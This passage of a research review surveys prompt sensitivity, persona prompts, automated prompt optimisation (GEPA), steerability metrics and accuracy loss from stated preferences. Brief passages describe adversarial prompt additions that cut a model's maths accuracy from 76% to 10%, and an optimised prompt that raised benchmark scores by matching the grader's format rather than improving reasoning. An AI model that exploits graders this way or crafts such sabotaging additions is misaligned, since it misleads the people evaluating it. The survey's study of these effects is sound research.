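Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, approach the problem through control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems towards a desired state. They call an output reachable if some prompt makes the model produce it when the model always picks its most likely token. They took short passages from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and used algorithms to search for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would produce the target when placed before the passage.

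| Target token | Share reached |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | at least 97% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | at least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking (one model) | 46% |

Adding four or fewer tokens made some of a model's least likely next tokens its most likely. A suitable prompt may exist even where the search found none, so these figures are lower limits. Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on how much added text can change the result of self-attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. If the existing text pushes the result too far from the target, no added text of a given length can correct it, though longer additions can correct more. The proof covers a single layer, not a whole model.

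All these experiments concern one token, while Ruth's reply has dozens, and thousands of different replies would please her. The search also requires the target in advance, but Ruth asks about her fern because she doesn't know the answer. As Miehling and colleagues note, neither set of results describes what an effective prompt looks like.

### Inside the model

Researchers have also studied what a prompt changes inside the model. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space where some directions correspond to meanings, such as the direction from bad to good.

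Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, placed 9,493 common English words in this space under different system prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B with no system prompt, a word's position between conservative and liberal was almost uncorrelated with its position between bad and good (0.02). Adding the one-sentence prompt "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" raised the correlation to 0.75, so that words closer to the liberal end were also closer to the good end. The matching prompt for a conservative Republican reversed the relation, so that words closer to the conservative end were also closer to the good end, with a correlation of 0.79.

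Word associations changed in much the same way across eight models, and the changes resembled the differences between the associations found in liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. This fits the Bayesian view that a prompt selects among kinds of text the model has already learned.

It is less clear how deeply the prompt changes the model. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, and the model took on the identity in every test. They then applied a classifier that uses the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. False claims that Darwin's contemporaries believed, such as that light travels through an ether, still scored close to other false claims. The prompt changed the model's answers far more than its internal representation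 of what is true.

Kozlowski and colleagues ran a similar test and found larger shifts. Their truth classifiers, trained without a persona, rated contested liberal claims as mostly true with no system prompt and mostly untrue under the conservative prompt. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Sturgeon and colleagues tested settled facts, and Kozlowski and colleagues' classifiers also mostly stayed accurate on those. The studies also read the activations at different points. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues read them at the last token before the reply, where personas have the largest effect. Kozlowski and colleagues' classifiers may therefore partly have picked up the answer the model was about to give.

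A prompted persona seems to overlap with the model's other personas rather than being separate from them. *Many Are My Names* (2026) breaks activations down into simpler features and finds that personas are spread over many of them and continuous with the default Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded activations while three models played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The main dimension, which runs from fantastical characters to ones like the default Assistant, was nearly the same in all three models, but by the third dimension one model had little in common with the other two. Since the roles share so few dimensions, a prompt for one trait will probably change others too, in ways that differ between models.

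Instructions and examples also seem to work through partly different mechanisms. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, presented either as an instruction or as a series of examples. For each form, the study identified the 20 attention heads (the units that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to performance. The two lists shared only seven heads in the smaller Llama models tested and four in the larger ones. This may help explain why Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues got their best scores by combining a written preference with past texts, though naming capitals is very different from matching someone's style.

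Researchers can reproduce the effect of some instructions without putting them in the prompt. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) took vectors from the activations produced by formatting instructions and added them to models that received no such instruction. The models met the format requirement about 10% of the time without the vectors and much more often with them. For some instructions, then, the model holds something like a variable, which researchers can isolate and make stronger or weaker. Ruth can't see this variable in her prompt, though, and finding it requires access to the model's activations.

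## Why is the wording of prompts found by trial and error?

No theory, including the Bayesian one, predicts whether "briefly", "concisely" or "in two sentences" will work best for Ruth. She or her developer has to try a wording, read the replies and revise, which is the practice that Yu and colleagues object to. Without such a theory, researchers have catalogued techniques. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, covers the 58 that Schulhoff and colleagues identified, and acknowledges that writing a fully specified prompt can be slow and frustrating.

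*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) argues that prompting can also be a science, in which researchers vary prompts systematically to find regularities in a model's output. Researchers have run many such experiments and found that output is very sensitive to wording, but they have found only a few regularities that would help someone choose a prompt.

### Formatting and paraphrase

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested formatting choices that shouldn't matter. They wrote rules that generate equivalent layouts of one template, such as by putting "Passage" in capitals or replacing a colon with a dash. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten layouts at random, kept the instruction and examples the same, and compared the best layout with the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and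 with LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model, the gap reached 76 points. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning didn't remove the effect. A layout that worked well with one model often didn't work well with another, so developers couldn't simply look up good layouts.

Part of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted an answer as correct if the model gave it the highest probability among the listed options, rather than by reading the model's reply. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared such automatic scoring with a second model that read each reply and judged whether it matched the known answer, using seven models, six benchmarks and 12 paraphrased templates. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard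 deviation was half a point when the second model judged the replies.

Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct, but their own human check is less reassuring. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, and 48% of the hardest science questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. This is a strict test, since one differing verdict out of 12 is enough to fail it. The changes largely cancel out in an average over many questions, but they can still affect Ruth, who asks one question at a time.

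The judge also has a prompt, so *JudgeSense* (2026) argues against Hua and colleagues that if the judge absorbs a benchmark's sensitivity to wording, somebody still has to measure the judge's own sensitivity. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) did so in a very small test, with ten questions and two equivalent instructions for choosing the better of two responses. GPT-4o mini usually picked the same response under both instructions on eight of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on seven. The problem is probably worse in tests of personalisation, because a judge of tone or length lacks the correct answer that Hua and colleagues' judge had to compare with.

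Most of this research measures accuracy, while Ruth cares about length and tone. Sclar and colleagues point out that their method would also work for text length or formality, but they didn't test it. The most direct evidence on preferences is still the large gain Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues got from rewriting their templates.

### Are stronger models less sensitive?

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on average, compared with the original questions, under the most harmful change of each type.

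| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray quotation marks and blank lines | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
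| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues see this as evidence that scale does not cure sensitivity. That seems right, but scale does appear to reduce it. The average drop for Llama 3.1 halves between the 8B and the 70B model, though the Qwen models show no steady trend. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity falls systematically with size within a series of models, and that chat models are less sensitive than their base models. GPT-5's figures may overstate its sensitivity, because Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. However, letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step only reduced its average drop on the most harmful typing errors from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less sensitive.

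The paraphrase column is the most relevant to Ruth's choice between "briefly" and "concisely", and its numbers are small for every model except GPT-5. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that it may have cleaned up the questions in ways that make them easier for models. People's own rewordings could hurt performance more.

### Folk rules

Users have come up with rules of thumb for wording prompts, such as being polite, offering a tip or making a threat. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested politeness by asking GPT-4o difficult science questions 100 times each, with prompts that began with either "Please" or "I order you to". Accuracy on single questions differed by up to 60 percentage points, but which wording did better varied by question, and the differences balanced out over the whole set. Telling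 the model how to format its answer helped more consistently.

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. In a follow-up study, *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested five models with eight threats, bribes and appeals, including a threat to kick a puppy after a wrong answer and an offer of a trillion-dollar tip. Hardly any had a meaningful effect overall. A story about a mother's cancer treatment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on engineering questions by nearly 10 points. A fake email threatening to shut the model down lowered the scores of both Gemini models, because they responded to the email instead of answering the question.

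Accuracy on individual questions again differed between prompts, by up to 36 points. Some of that is probably chance, because each prompt had only 25 trials per question. On a question that a model gets right half the time, two identical prompts would differ by 28 points or more about one time in fifteen. The 60-point differences over 100 trials are much too large to be due to chance.

According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the best level of politeness in a prompt varies with language and culture, and exaggerated politeness brings no reliable benefit.

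*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) offers a reason why such rules fail. Across four models, a single template was rarely the best or the worst on every example. The fit between a particular phrasing and a particular example accounted for 54% of the variation in results on single examples. If the same holds for preferences, a standing instruction that has to cover all of Ruth's questions may give her an ideal answer about ferns but do badly on her tax question.

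Researchers have found some patterns. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with better average results also gave steadier results when their style changed. The steadier prompts tended to contain specialist terms and explicit instructions. This gives Ruth some reason to prefer "Answer in two sentences" to "I like things short", although it doesn't show how the two would compare on her model. Other patterns depend on the model. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that in the Qwen 1.5 and Llama 3.2 series, smaller models were more sensitive to edits in the second half of a prompt and larger ones to edits in the first half.

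### What prompts leave out

What a prompt omits also affects the output. Ruth told the model to be brief and formal, but not whether she wants headings, examples or warnings, so the model uses its defaults. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied this with three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. For each task they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as "produce skimmable outputs", and wrote prompts that stated ten of them. They then checked the outputs against all 20.

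Models met a requirement less often when the prompt left it out, by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did better with unstated requirements about format (70.7%) than with conditional ones (22.9%), such as warning about the weather when it matters.

Relying on these guesses is risky because they change with the model. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the new version was 48% less likely than the old one to produce skimmable text unprompted. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, large drops in how well the models met requirements were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A prompt that had worked for months could therefore produce worse answers after an update, even if the user hadn't changed it.

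Stating every requirement also causes a problem, because models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. Models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the requirements conflicted, but compliance also fell where there was no obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's compliance with a request to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3%. Newer models can probably handle longer lists, but prompt writers still have to decide which requirements are worth stating, and that depends on what the model already does by default.

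### How people write prompts

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found in 2023 that people struggled to specify what they wanted from a model and generalised from single successes. Yang and colleagues draw on that work and on later studies of software developers to describe how developers usually write prompts. A developer writes a short prompt, notices a problem in the output, adds an instruction and tries again, often without keeping track of earlier versions. The resulting prompt covers the failures the developer happened to see.

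Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests that this routine also adds text that has no effect. Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' published prompts, even when the prompt didn't mention them.

People are tempted to generalise from one success because comparing wordings fairly takes so much work. Suppose one wording gives Ruth a reply she likes 60% of the time and another does 75% of the time. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, she would need to read about 150 replies to each, which nobody does for a question about a houseplant. Sliders and other graphical controls might spare users some of the guesswork, but whoever connects a slider to the model still has to find out what effect it has.

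### Letting software do the search

A program can read 300 replies without getting bored, so the main answer to the complaint about trial and error is to automate it. One widely used method is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced. It needs a starting prompt, a set of example requests, a limit on the number of runs, and a function that gives each output a score and a written comment. The software sets aside some of the examples for validation, and then repeats these steps:

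1. Pick a prompt from the pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt. The choice is random among prompts that do best on at least one validation example, and favours those that lead on many.
2. Run the model with that prompt on a few of the other examples and collect the scores and comments.
3. Show a language model the prompt, the outputs, the scores and the comments. Ask it to work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
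4. Run the rewritten prompt on the same few examples. If the score hasn't improved, discard it.
5. If the score has improved, add the new prompt to the pool and score it on all the validation examples.

When the runs are used up, the software returns the prompt with the best average on the validation examples. Agrawal and colleagues also tested a different step 1, in which they always revised the prompt with the best average. The search got stuck early, and the gain on four tasks was half as large.

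GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score on six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2. It raised Qwen 3 8B's average from 45.2 to 54.9, while reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 with about six times as many runs. IFBench, which tests how well a model follows instructions, is the benchmark closest to Ruth's problem. The gains there were smaller, from 47.8 to 52.7 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 36.9 to 38.6 for Qwen.

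### Where does the score come from?

GEPA used 678 runs to find its best IFBench prompt for Qwen. Each run needs a score, and Ruth won't score 678 answers herself. A model could score them instead, but the search would then find the prompt whose answers that model scores highest, and the model would still need information about Ruth's preferences to score as she would.

The software can also test candidate prompts on Ruth's past choices. It uses the implicit reward to count how many of her preference pairs each prompt ranks correctly, without generating any new replies. But a prompt can score well by luck. Suppose Ruth has 30 pairs and the software tries 100 prompts that contain no information about her taste. If their results are independent, the best prompt will typically still rank about 22 of the 30 pairs correctly.

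A score alone may not be enough, either. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to improve the citations in reports by a GPT-5.4 research agent. The optimised prompts improved results on new topics when GEPA received separate feedback on each aspect of a citation, such as whether the link worked and whether the source supported the claim, but made them worse when it received a single overall number. Similarly, Yang and colleagues got inconsistent results from two off-the-shelf optimisers on their tasks, but one of them improved accuracy by 5.8% once it received scores based on the individual requirements.

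For Ruth, this means somebody should score length and tone separately, which her choices don't do. A developer who has named the properties and built a check for each has already done much of the work an explicit attribute method requires. Yang and colleagues' other optimiser goes further in this direction by searching for the best combination of requirements to include, which improved accuracy by 3.8% and cut the prompt's length by more than 40%.

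### Overfitting, transfer and length

Lumer and colleagues also tested whether a search's gain held on new topics. The score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the 24 validation tasks, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about topics not used in the search, a gain less than half as large. They attribute the difference mainly to choosing the top scorer on a small sample with a noisy judge, which is also the problem with Ruth's 30 pairs.

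Prompts can also raise scores by fitting answers to the scoring rules. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt included an instruction to give only the final answer, in the notation the marking software required, which turned near-misses into exact matches. The mathematics didn't improve, but the change would still benefit a user with strong views on format.

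Evidence on whether optimised prompts transfer between models is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues used prompts that GEPA had developed on Qwen 3 8B unchanged on GPT-4.1 mini, where they produced about three-quarters of the gain from a search on GPT-4.1 mini itself. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that the benefit did not reliably carry over. One optimised prompt raised GPT-5.4 mini's algebra score from 50% to 61%, but on Claude Sonnet 4.6, hand-written prompts beat the optimised ones on both benchmarks. Even a search on the target model can fail. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on eight models and saw improvements, no change and declines, depending on the combination. On varied reasoning problems, *p1* (2026) found that GEPA barely improved on the original model's performance.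 A cautious developer would therefore test the prompt again after every model update, and perhaps repeat the search.

The resulting prompts are in plain English, but they can be long and hard to explain. In Lumer and colleagues' experiment, the agent's two prompts grew from 1,069 words to 3,611. Nearly half of the final text was a list of answers that the software had copied from the training questions, and a controlled test showed that this list did not improve performance, even on those same questions. A short hand-written version of the useful advice reproduced most of the gain. Someone who studies an optimised prompt can sometimes extract what works, but this takes more experiments.

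Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, to find harmless-looking additions that make a model fail. The most effective prompt mixed the instructions for a maths test with remarks about honey, the Nile and the sleep of dolphins, and it cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. Accuracy fell because most replies ended with the words "final answer", copied from the formatting instruction, instead of the number, not because the remarks made the model worse at mathematics.

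## How far can a prompt shift a model, and what else changes?

That last prompt used a formatting instruction to make a model fail, but ordinary preferences can have unintended effects too. If Ruth asks for brief, formal answers, the model may shorten them too much or too little. It may also change its vocabulary or get more facts wrong, which she didn't ask for.

### One trait at a time

Miehling and colleagues measured how far a system prompt moves a model on 32 traits, including agreeableness, risk-seeking and political liberalism. They took statements from a dataset by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. For each trait, it contains statements typical of people who have the trait and of people who lack it. The test has four steps:

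1. Put k statements from one side in the system prompt, after the line "You abide by the following principles".
2. Show the model a different statement about the same trait and ask whether it is something the model would say.
3. Compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and record the likelier one as the answer.
4. Repeat with statements from both sides, so that a general tendency to say yes cancels out.

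The answers give the model's profile on the trait, which is an estimate, with its uncertainty, of how likely the model is to answer as someone with the trait would. Write p for the profile without steering and $p_k^+$ for the profile after k statements in favour of the trait. A model that gave every answer in favour of the trait would have the profile $\hat{p}^+$, and one that gave every answer against it would have $\hat{p}^-$. The steerability index for moving upwards is

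$$\gamma_k^{+} = \frac{W(p, \hat{p}^{+}) - W(p_k^{+}, \hat{p}^{+})}{W(\hat{p}^{+}, \hat{p}^{-})}$$

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For these profiles, it is roughly the difference between their averages, so the index is close to the change in probability. For example, if one statement raises a model's probability from 0.60 to 0.80, the index is about 0.2. A negative index means that the prompt moved the model in the opposite direction from the one intended.

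A matching index measures downward steering. The formula gives a positive number for successful steering in either direction, but Miehling and colleagues print the downward results with a minus sign, as in this table of average results for personality traits with a single statement in the prompt.

| Model | Steered up | Steered down |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +0.20 | −0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.23 | −0.56 |
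| Granite 7B | +0.07 | −0.19 |
| Granite 13B | +0.12 | −0.21 |
| Phi-3 mini | +0.10 | −0.35 |
| Phi-3 medium | +0.23 | −0.45 |

Over four groups of traits (personality, politics, ethics and risks), Llama 3 8B averaged +0.22 and −0.56. One sentence can move a model a long way. More statements usually moved the models further, but the more capable models levelled off after fewer statements. All six models are small and date from around 2024, so current models may shift by different amounts.

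Much of the gap between upward and downward steering may only reflect where the models start, rather than resistance to steering in some directions, as Miehling and colleagues conclude. Without steering, Llama 3 8B scored 0.978 for agreeableness, so no prompt could raise that score much. Its average over all 32 traits was 0.75, which leaves three times as much room below as above. The index doesn't correct for this, because it divides by the full length of the scale rather than the room left in the chosen direction.

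The two prompts look about equally strong in log odds, the scale in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. If a trait starts at 0.75, a rise of 0.22 takes it to 0.97 and a fall of 0.56 takes it to 0.19. In log odds, the rise is 2.4 and the fall is 2.5. This is only a rough check, since it applies average shifts to an average starting point. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) also measures shifts in log odds, and found the opposite asymmetry. Models that clearly favoured one of two moral choices were generally easier to push further towards it, although there were exceptions. In roughly 40% of cases where a model had no clear preference, one direction was still significantly easier.

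If a model tends to write long answers, "briefly" may look like a stronger instruction than "at length", even if both are equally strong, because the answers can shrink more than they can grow.

Some models hardly respond to persona prompts. In a similar set-up, *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) put a short persona description in the system prompt and gave models a Norwegian questionnaire about moral values. The personas shifted the answers of three models that passed an attention check by large amounts in the expected direction, but did not shift those of the models that failed it.

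Yes/no answers may also be a poor guide to how a model writes. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge this, but give an example in which the model's writing matched its yes/no answers. They asked Llama 3 8B whether it often starts arguments. Without steering, it replied that it was a digital assistant with no personal interactions. After a single steering statement about ignoring other people's needs, it said it loved to "stir the pot".

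A more serious gap for Ruth's purposes is that the test measures only the trait being steered. If a statement about agreeableness also made the model less honest, the agreeableness index would not reflect it.

### Several properties at once

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts and measured both the requested change and the unrequested ones. They scored each text on four properties, using fixed formulas instead of a judge model.

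| Property | How the formula works | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | US school grade, from words per sentence and syllables per word | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise it; pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | average length of a stretch of text before too many words repeat | 44.8 | 128.5 |
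| Length | number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

The range from 0 to 1 covers the middle 95% of 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and television recaps. (Ruth's twelve-word answer about the fern would be off the bottom of the length scale.) Each text is thus a point with four coordinates, and so is each request. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the goal and $\hat{z}$ the model's rewrite. The steering error is the straight-line distance between goal and rewrite:

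$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat{z} \rVert$$

This error has two parts. One lies along the line from the original to the goal, and we can write it as $e_{\parallel}$. The other, $e_{\perp}$, lies at right angles to that line. Chang and colleagues scale them differently:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert e_{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\lVert e_{\perp} \rVert}{\lVert \hat{z} - z_0 \rVert}$$

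Miscalibration is the shortfall or overshoot relative to the distance the user asked for. The side-effects score, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, is the unrequested movement relative to the distance the text actually moved.

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and the user wants the difficulty raised to 0.6 without making the text more formal. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.6. It is 0.1 short on difficulty and 0.2 too high on formality, so the steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2}$, or 0.22. Miscalibration is the 0.1 shortfall divided by the requested change of 0.3, or 0.33. The text moved by 0.2 on both properties, a total distance of 0.28, so the side-effects score is the 0.2 change in formality divided by 0.28, or 0.71.

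The side-effects score depends only on the direction of the movement. A score of 0.71 means the text moved at 45 degrees to the requested direction. A rewrite that moved a tenth as far in the same direction would also score 0.71, even though a reader might not notice any change. In a space with four properties, a random direction would typically score about 0.9.

### Why formal texts become harder to read

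The main test used 64 texts with 32 goals each. Every goal changed three of the four properties, and a template phrased it as an instruction such as "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal". The template added "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. Chang and colleagues scored goals and rewrites in the same coarse steps, so that a model wouldn't lose points because "slightly" doesn't specify an exact amount.

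Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452. Picking random levels for each property would give 0.770, so the instructions helped, but the rewrites were still far from the goals. GPT-4.1 did only slightly better, at 0.429. Larger models came closer to the requested size of change: median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved. The lowest median was 0.718, for Llama 3.3 70B, so even that model typically moved texts in a direction about 46 degrees off the requested one. None of the models in this test is newer than 2025.

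Many of the side effects involve qualities that usually go together in writing. When users asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read and didn't mention formality, it also made the text more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when a request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the test showed the same gap.

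One rewrite shows how this happens. Asked to make a Reddit post more formal and easier to read, Llama 3.1 8B turned "i know x from high school" into a sentence about "the individual in question", who was "an acquaintance from high school". Replacing verbs and pronouns with nouns raised the formality score. But it also raised the average word length from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which alone added about seven school grades to the reading level.

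Ruth may have this problem too. She wants text that is more formal and shorter, but Chang and colleagues note that people rarely ask for that combination, while they often ask for more formal and longer text. They didn't report a separate test of Ruth's combination, so we can't say how large the effect on her answers would be. Such an effect would fit with Lu and colleagues' finding that a few dimensions inside a model account for most of the variation among its roles.

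The models may not have simply copied the pattern from human writing. In a preliminary analysis, Chang and colleagues removed the influence of the original text and the request from Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites, then examined how the remaining changes correlated. Many of the correlations were the reverse of those in the original texts, so the model seems to link some properties in its own way.

But some measured side effects may not matter to a reader. When Llama 3.1 8B judged which of two versions was more formal or harder to read, it agreed with the formulas 73% of the time. It agreed only 67% of the time on lexical diversity. A small model is a weak judge, but the formulas are also crude. The formality score counts parts of speech, so it doesn't distinguish a slang noun from any other noun.

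### Better wording, more attempts or more training

Chang and colleagues' standard prompt told the model not to change anything beyond what was requested, even if the result sounded unnatural. They tried eight kinds of prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, including some that asked the model to plan its edits first and some that gave specific advice, such as combining short sentences. Dropping the warning against other changes and adding the advice cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, perhaps because the warning had made the model too cautious. Side effects remained severe with every prompt. The trial covered only one small model and didn't include automated prompt searches like GEPA.

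Generating several rewrites and keeping the best one works better. When software kept the closest to the goal of four attempts per request, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any model with only one attempt, including GPT-4.1. So the model can produce better rewrites but rarely does. Further gains require many more attempts, since each doubling, up to 128, lowered the median error by at most 0.031. To choose the best attempt, the software also needs the goal as a set of numbers. Ruth's sentence doesn't supply these, so this method requires explicit attributes.

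Chang and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, with a reward for low steering error. They simplified the task to two properties, reading difficulty and formality, and asked the model to change only one at a time. The table shows average scores on new texts.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
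| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the steering error by more than half, mainly because the model moved texts much closer to the requested distance. Side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model's figure was lower partly because it returned 13.2% of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects. The trained model stopped doing this. A developer can't reward only one kind of accuracy, because the models in the last two rows each did well on the measure they were trained for and badly on the other.

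Chang and colleagues also report that training separated the two properties. Before training, side effects averaged 0.216 when a request moved both properties in the same direction and 0.330 when it moved them in opposite directions. Afterwards the averages were 0.322 and 0.317. The gap closed mostly because side effects increased for the easier, same-direction requests. Unchanged texts may have made the earlier figures look better here too, so it's hard to tell how much the model learned about separating difficulty from formality. It did find some sensible techniques. When it made the Reddit post more formal, it again used longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which kept the reading level down.

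Side effects can also go beyond style. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) checks whether steering methods reduce fluency, general ability or safety. For users who rely on a model's answers, the most important side effect is probably a loss of accuracy.

### Do preferences make answers less accurate?

In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how stated preferences affect the correctness of answers to about 7,200 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, common sense and popular misconceptions. They asked each question with and without a preference that should affect only the presentation, such as "I prefer straightforward and concise responses". Their main measure is the breakage rate, the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the preference but incorrectly with it. The breakage rate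 was 5.0% for GPT-4.1, 5.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and 26.3% for Mistral 7B.

The breakage rate counts only losses, but a preference can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Okite and colleagues report how much the sets of right answers with and without a preference overlap, which lets us work out the gains. The table shows approximate numbers for every 1,000 questions that a model answered correctly without a preference.

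| Model | Newly wrong | Newly right | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 38 | −12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 47 | −9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 115 | 50 | −65 |
| Mistral 7B | 263 | 127 | −136 |

The overall loss was only about 1% for the two stronger models, but nearly 14% for Mistral 7B. Many of the answers that changed from right to wrong may reflect the ordinary sensitivity to wording that Sclar and colleagues found, rather than a conflict between truth and preference. Irrelevant preferences, such as a liking for plant-based skincare, made 5.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's right answers wrong, almost the same share as relevant preferences did. For Mistral 7B, irrelevant preferences made 20.6% of right answers wrong.

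What the preference asks for sometimes matters. On questions about popular misconceptions, requests for background or examples turned more correct answers into wrong ones than requests for clarity or brevity did. When asked how many times a cat can die, one model correctly answered "once", but with a preference in the prompt, it chose the option that a cat has nine lives and illustrated the saying with examples. Ruth's taste for short answers seems safer on questions like this, but Okite and colleagues warn that on harder problems, a request for brevity can cut out reasoning the model needs. They found no consistent pattern on the academic questions.

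Training a model on preferences doesn't necessarily help it follow them. Okite and colleagues tested Janus, the version of Mistral 7B that Lee and colleagues trained on varied system messages. Janus failed to follow the preference on 19.5% of the questions it could answer, compared with 12.4% for the standard chat version. Its higher failure rate may be partly because the test used multiple-choice questions, while Janus was trained on open-ended requests.

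There is little evidence on newer models. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on school mathematics, common sense and academic knowledge. Adding a user profile to the prompt lowered accuracy by up to 4.3%. The profiles combined preferences with age, profession, health and emotional state, so the result doesn't show the effect of preferences alone. None of these accuracy tests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

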